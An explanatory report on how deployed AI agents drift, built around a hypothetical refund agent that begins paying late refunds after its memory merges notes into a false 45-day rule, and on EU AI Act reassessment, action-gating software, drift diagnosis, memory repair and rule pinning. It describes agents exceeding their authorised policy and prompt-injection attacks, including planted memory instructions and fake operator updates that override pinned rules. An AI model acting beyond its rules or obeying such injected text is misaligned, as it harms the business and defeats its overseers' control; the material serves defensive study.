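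The AI Act's treatment of planned changes has a similar effect, but with less outside control. The FDA reviews a plan before the manufacturer can rely on it, whereas the provider of a hiring agent normally carries out its own conformity assessment, so it would also be judging its own plan. CERRE observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment. A provider could try to avoid reassessments by declaring that its agent may shortlist anywhere between 10% and 60% of applicants. It should then have to show that the agent meets the requirements at both ends of that range.

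Plans work best for changes that a provider schedules, such as retraining or a new model. They can't list forms of drift that nobody has imagined, but they can limit their effects, for example by requiring a review whenever the agent approves a refund after day 30.

A plan for one system may also miss how changes to that system affect others. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses a system that scores patients' risk before surgery, and two others use those scores to advise on anaesthetics and to set alarm levels on the ward. An update that follows the first system's plan makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But the update also slightly changes what the scores mean, so the other two systems may work less well even though nobody has changed them. The refund agent would have the same problem if it relied on another vendor's fraud scores.

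### What would settle the matter

The consolidated text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 96* requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification. It sets no deadline for them, although it requires separate guidelines on overlaps with product law by 1 August 2027. CERRE recommends that the guidelines on substantial modification include criteria, a typology of changes, and lists of changes that do and don't qualify, similar to existing EU guidance on medical software. Its proposed typology covers new training, tools, prompts, safeguards and arrangements for human oversight, but doesn't specifically mention memory that an agent accumulates in use.

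For drifting agents, the guidelines would need to establish whether a change must result from somebody's action, and whether a provider can plan for drift by setting limits on its effects without predicting its causes. They should also cover connected systems. The draft guidelines on classification already treat agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose as a single system, and the Commission could apply the same principle to modifications.

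Guidelines would show how authorities are likely to act, but they are not binding. Only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. A useful test case would involve a hiring agent that began to rank applicants with career breaks lower while its memory grew but its model, prompt and tools stayed the same. The Court would have to decide whether this was a change to the system and, if so, when the provider should have reassessed it.

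## Which corrections work on a drifted agent

Suppose that one Monday in October, the refund agent's decisions differ from the approved answers on 22 of the 200 fixed cases, when four would be normal. The agent's live approval rate has risen from 60% to 63%. The retailer has to limit the damage, find the cause, repair the agent and deal with the refunds already paid.

### Confirming the alarm

Staff start by rerunning the 200 cases. If the differences came from run-to-run variation, most of them would now appear on other cases. Suppose 18 of the same cases differ again. All 18 are returns of unwanted goods between day 31 and day 45, which the agent used to refuse and now approves. The fixed set contains more late returns than customers send, so the live rate has risen by only three points.

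Staff also check whether a manager has extended the return window. If so, the agent would be right and the approved answers would be out of date. These checks require the stored cases, the approved answers and dated copies of the policy. The retailer couldn't tell from the live approval rate alone whether customers had begun to send different requests.

### Limiting the agent's authority

Switching the agent off would leave staff with 2,000 requests a week, or 100 hours of work at three minutes each. Since the 18 cases are all late returns, the retailer can let the agent continue with everything else and require approval for payments requested after day 30. If 200 requests a week arrive that late, reviewing them would take staff about ten hours.

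Adding this limit to the prompt wouldn't guarantee that the agent obeyed it. Kaptein and colleagues, in the conceptual paper subtitled "Policies on Paths", propose that separate software judge each action before it happens, in light of the steps that led to it. Each rule is a function:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A identifies the agent, P is its path so far, s* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the company's agents, such as which agents have accessed which data. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. The same inputs always give the same result, so an auditor can reproduce it.

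The retailer's rule would return 1 if s* is a payment, P contains a delivery date more than 30 days ago, and P contains no approval. Another rule could add up the payments in P, so that two payments of 130 euros for one order count as 260. Ordinary access permissions can't express either rule, because they depend only on the agent and the type of action.

The software combines the results into one score:

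v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃) …

Depending on v, the rules' combined score, the system lets the action pass, blocks it and ends the task, or "steers" the agent by adding a hint or asking a person. Combined rules can block an action that none of them would block alone. If five rules each return 0.1, v is about 0.41, so a company that blocks everything above 0.4 would stop a refund. Kaptein and colleagues therefore recommend running new rules in a log-only mode before enforcing them.

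The paper reports no experiments, and two of its three authors work for Kyvvu, which develops such software. The paper lists behavioural drift as an open problem, because an agent can change gradually while each action stays below the threshold. The approach is therefore better suited to containing a fault that staff have already found than to discovering one.

The limit also depends on the employee who approves the late refunds. She may start to click "approve" by habit, especially if nearly every request is harmless. The retailer can measure this by mixing ten old cases with known answers into her queue each week. It should also show her the order and the policy before the agent's explanation, since Palod and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

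### Finding where the drift began

If the retailer has kept monthly snapshots of the agent's model version, prompt, tools and memory, staff can run the 18 cases on older versions to find the month when its behaviour changed. They start in the middle of the period from January to October and halve it each time, so they need at most four tests. Suppose the 1 August version refuses the late returns and the 1 September version approves them. Staff then check the August traces and find that the late approvals began on the 14th. Without snapshots, staff could look for the first unusual approval in the log, but it might be a one-off mistake.

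Staff also need to know where an individual run went wrong. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* describes an automatic procedure for this, in which one small language model performs five tasks:

1. Decide whether a step is aligned with the original task or has drifted from it.
2. If it has drifted, list the writes, meaning successful actions that changed something outside the agent, and any irrelevant reads.
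3. Identify the applications involved, so that the software can fetch their documentation.
4. Use the documentation to sort the writes into reversible and irreversible ones.
5. Either return the agent to the step before the drift or send a person a report.

A separate detector has to supply the suspected starting point. The procedure works backwards from there until it finds several aligned steps in a row, because a drifted agent may briefly return to its task. If the procedure stops after two aligned steps, it might produce the following for one of the late refunds.

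| Step | Action | Verdict | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Saves a note that it granted a refund on day 41 | Drifted | Note, which staff can delete |
| 6 | Tells the customer that her money is coming | Drifted | Message, which nobody can unsend |
| 5 | Pays 140 euros | Drifted | Payment, which is hard to recover |
| 4 | Retrieves a note that gives the window as 45 days, and follows it | Drifted | None |
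| 3 | Fetches the returns policy (30 days) | Aligned | None |
| 2 | Fetches the order (delivered 41 days ago) | Aligned | None |

The published algorithm never checks steps after the suspected starting point. If the detector had flagged step 4, the algorithm would have missed the payment, so the retailer should start from the end of the run.

The correction depends on the type of drift. If the agent only read data and the cause was a passing mistake, the framework resets the conversation to an earlier step and lets the agent continue. If the cause is still there, such as a malicious email in the agent's mailbox, the framework also adds a warning. If the agent wrote anything, the case goes to a person, because resetting the conversation won't undo what the agent wrote.

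The researchers tested the first two types on 40 tasks in AppWorld, the environment with simulated apps, by inserting a malicious instruction into the agent's history. An agent built on GPT-4o completed about 35% of the tasks when undisturbed, none after a passing disturbance, and 27.5% when a trained model with two billion parameters directed the recovery. With the same model untrained, it completed none. When the cause persisted, the agent completed 35% after recovery, compared with 42.5% undisturbed. An agent built on the weaker GPT-4o-mini often failed to use the warning, so it completed only 7.5% after recovery, compared with 20% undisturbed.

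The numbers are small (27.5% is 11 tasks), and the drift was sudden and artificial. The researchers also did not test drift involving writes end to end, and every wrongly paid refund involves a write. For the retailer, the procedure would mainly be useful for preparing the report for a person.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Staff now restore one component at a time. As in the earlier example, restoring January's memory is the only change that removes most of the differences, so the memory is the likely cause. The agent's stated reasons can help narrow the search. If it wrote "within the 45-day window" when it approved the refunds, staff can search its notes for that number, delete the matching note in a test copy and rerun the cases.

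Suppose a retailer finds that its agent regularly merges notes in its memory. On 14 August, the agent combined "the window is 30 days" and "goodwill refund granted on day 45" into "the window is 45 days". If nobody had kept earlier versions of the memory, the retailer could only have tried one remedy after another.

| Cause | Remedy | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty memory | Remove the entry and repair what depends on it | Tested on real models with planted faults |
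| Rule lost in compaction | Store the rule separately and restate it | Tested on real models |
| Passing or persistent disturbance during a run | Return to an earlier step, with a warning if needed | Tested on real models, but only where the agent had written nothing |
| New model version | Return to the old version or adapt the prompt | Recommended here; the fixed cases can test it |
| Changed prompt or tool | Restore the earlier version | Recommended here; the fixed cases can test it |
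| Fault learned in training | Retrain the model | Recommended here as a last resort |
| Gradual deterioration in long use | Summarise the history, reset the agent or add examples of approved behaviour | Simulated by Rath |
| Unknown cause | Narrow the agent's permissions | Argued by Kaptein and colleagues |

### Clearing or repairing memory

Deleting the faulty note may not be enough, because the agent has since saved its late approvals as further notes. Clearing the whole memory would remove all of these notes, but also everything useful the agent had stored.

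Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, compared several correction methods on 150 shopping, travel and customer-support cases. They planted faults in the memory of an agent built on GPT-4o, let it give a wrong answer, then told each method which memories were faulty. In one customer-support case, an update to the agent's notes had changed a refund window from 30 days to 45, much as happened at the retailer. That one error affected 21 memories and steps.

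Their own method uses records of which memories and tool results the agent relied on at each step. It uses these records to find the later steps that depended, directly or indirectly, on the faulty memory. It keeps conclusions that have independent support and redoes only the steps needed for a correct answer.

| Method | Correct answer after repair | Fault returned later | Good memories kept | Model calls per case |
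|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete all retrieved memories | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Follow the links and redo selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Follow the links and redo every step that can be rerun | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

The third column covers only cases in which the first repair succeeded. The researchers loaded the repaired memory into a fresh copy of the agent and repeated the last request. Outdated memories that should have been replaced were the worst problem. The agent gave the right answer after 94% of these repairs, but the fault returned in 78% of those apparent fixes. The retailer should therefore rerun its fixed cases in new sessions before it restores the agent's authority to pay late refunds.

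Following links succeeded in 12 more cases out of 150 than letting a model plan the repair. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, however, planning succeeded in one more case than following links. Each configuration ran only once. Following links also requires a log that connects each decision to the memories behind it, and a company can't reliably add those connections later.

Agents are less dependable at repairing their own memory. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted malicious instructions in 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. In one example, a supplier's document gives a payment procedure valid until 30 June. The agent stores the procedure without the expiry date and, in July, pays an invoice into an obsolete account.

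After planting each instruction, the researchers gave the agent a general request to repair its memory without naming the bad entry. On average, agents removed or neutralised the entry in 86.3% of cases, but they did so while keeping all the good memories they needed in only 56.1% of cases. The rate of complete success ranged from 21% to 93%. Even with the same model (GPT-5.5) and memory system (A-MEM), it was 93% in one agent framework and 24% in another. A retailer therefore can't rely on a vendor's results from a different set-up, and it needs a list of the memories that must be kept.

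*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes letting suspicious memories fade gradually while reinforcing the others, to avoid constant auditing. At the refund desk, immediately deleting a memory known to be wrong is safer, because the agent could still make payments based on it while it fades.

### Restating rules and goals

If compaction had removed a rule, the remedy would be to restore it and make sure it stays. Chen's study of how compaction affects company rules also tested a method called Constraint Pinning. The harness stores each rule outside the history, inserts it word for word after every compaction and checks that it is still there. Violations fell from 30% to zero across seven models, with 27 runs each. The pinned rule took up only about 47 tokens.

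In tests on three models, constantly reminding agents of a rule by pinning it did not make them refuse more permitted actions, such as purchases below the spending limit. Agents completed 99% of these actions with the rule pinned and 90% when it appeared only in the full history.

Pinning is vulnerable to fake policy updates, which matters for customer service. When a recent message was disguised as an update from the operator replacing the pinned rules, violations rose to 17%. Labelling the rules as impossible to override reduced this only to 10%. The retailer should therefore change rules through a separate system that customers' messages can't reach.

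Pinning also requires a way to identify the rules to pin. Wang and colleagues, who ran the email-deletion experiment, used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message and add any lasting instruction to a separate list. With the list attached to the compacted history, the tested model complied in 93% to 96% of cases, up from about 54%, which is close to guessing because the questions offered two answers. Restating the instruction didn't prevent every deletion in the email experiment, so staff should also check whether the summary describes the right task.

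Reminding an agent of its goal may not correct every kind of drift. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes commitment drift, in which the goal is missing from the agent's context, from binding drift, in which the goal is present but the agent no longer connects it to the right object. An invoice agent with binding drift might remember that it should hold one supplier's payments but hold another's instead. Repeating "hold the payment" would do little, but adding the supplier's account number might help.

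*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a second agent to detect and correct goal drift during the run. It argues that planning at the start and checking at the end are not enough, because a final check may come after much wasted effort. At a refund desk, the check may also come after the agent has paid the refund.

### Returning to an older version

If a model update had caused the alarm, the retailer could have returned to the previous version, provided that it had recorded which version it used and the provider still offered it. Providers retire old models, so the retailer should note the retirement date and test the successor on its fixed cases well in advance. After that date, it can only adapt the prompt to the successor or choose another model.

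The retailer should start new sessions after a rollback, because Menon and colleagues found that models can inherit drift from a conversation's history. It should also pin the version of the model that writes summaries, because that choice affects which rules remain after compaction.

Freezing a model also has drawbacks. The retailer would miss gains in accuracy and security fixes, such as better resistance to instructions hidden in customers' messages. The longer it waits to switch, the more the agent's behaviour changes at once. A reasonable compromise is to keep a version for a few months, then test and approve the next one on a planned date.

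Restoring a prompt is easier because the retailer owns the text. Kaptein and colleagues propose storing a hash of the agent's approved definition and comparing it with the running version at the start of each task. Every authorised change gets a new hash. The check would reveal an unapproved edit to the prompt, but not a change to a hosted model that keeps the same name. It would also miss a new note in the agent's memory unless the hash covers that memory. Tools on another company's server can also change without altering the retailer's definition.

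Retraining makes sense mainly for faults that remain after staff have corrected the prompt, memory and tools. It requires training access to the model and produces a new version that needs testing from the beginning. The retailer would also have to correct its recent decisions before using them as training data.

### A trial that compares remedies

The experiments on memory repair and pinned rules use faults that researchers planted, and end soon after the correction. None compares remedies on copies of the same drifted business agent over weeks of ordinary work.

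Researchers could run such a trial by planting a faulty note, a lost rule, a prompt edit or a model change in copies of a refund agent. They would randomly assign each copy to a targeted repair, a complete reset, a return to the last approved version or no correction. Over the next two months, they would measure how often the fault returned, what useful knowledge the agent lost, how many legitimate refunds it blocked and how many hours staff spent. They would need about 110 successfully repaired copies for each remedy to detect a difference in recurrence as large as the one in the memory experiment (12% versus 27%). Some of the planted changes should be improvements, to measure how often companies remove those too.

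### The refunds already paid

The agent has paid about 60 extra refunds a week for eight weeks, or around 480 refunds that the policy didn't allow. If they averaged 70 euros, they cost 33,600 euros. Staff can find them by searching the log for payments after day 30 without an approval. They should keep the copies of the faulty notes as evidence in a place where the agent can't retrieve them.

The retailer will probably let these customers keep the money, since it told them they were entitled to it. If the drift had instead made the agent wrongly refuse refunds, the retailer would have to find the affected customers and pay them, which would require readable delivery dates and messages. For decisions without a clear rule, such as goodwill refunds, staff would also have to rerun the cases with the corrected agent or judge them by hand. Neither would be possible if the log contained only hashes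 and the retailer had erased the originals.

### Whether to set a new baseline

After the repair, the agent differs from the approved answers on five of the 200 fixed cases, which is within its normal range. The retailer can lift the limit on late refunds and keep January's baseline, because the agent is again doing what the retailer approved.

Accepting October's behaviour as the new baseline just to stop the alarm would be a mistake. If the retailer did this after each three-point rise, approvals could go from 60% to 69% in three steps without anyone deciding that 69% was right. A rolling baseline has the same effect because it updates automatically.

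Some drift is worth keeping, though. To find out whether the changed decisions are improvements, the retailer can show staff the old and new decisions side by side, unlabelled, and ask which they prefer. If staff chose at random, they would prefer the new decision in 15 or more of 18 cases less than 1% of the time, so a result like that would probably reflect a real preference.

If the retailer decides that a 45-day window is good for business, it should change the written policy, update the approved answers for the affected cases and formally approve the new baseline. It should also check whether the change requires a new assessment. It should keep January's baseline on file so that staff can still measure the total change since the first approval.
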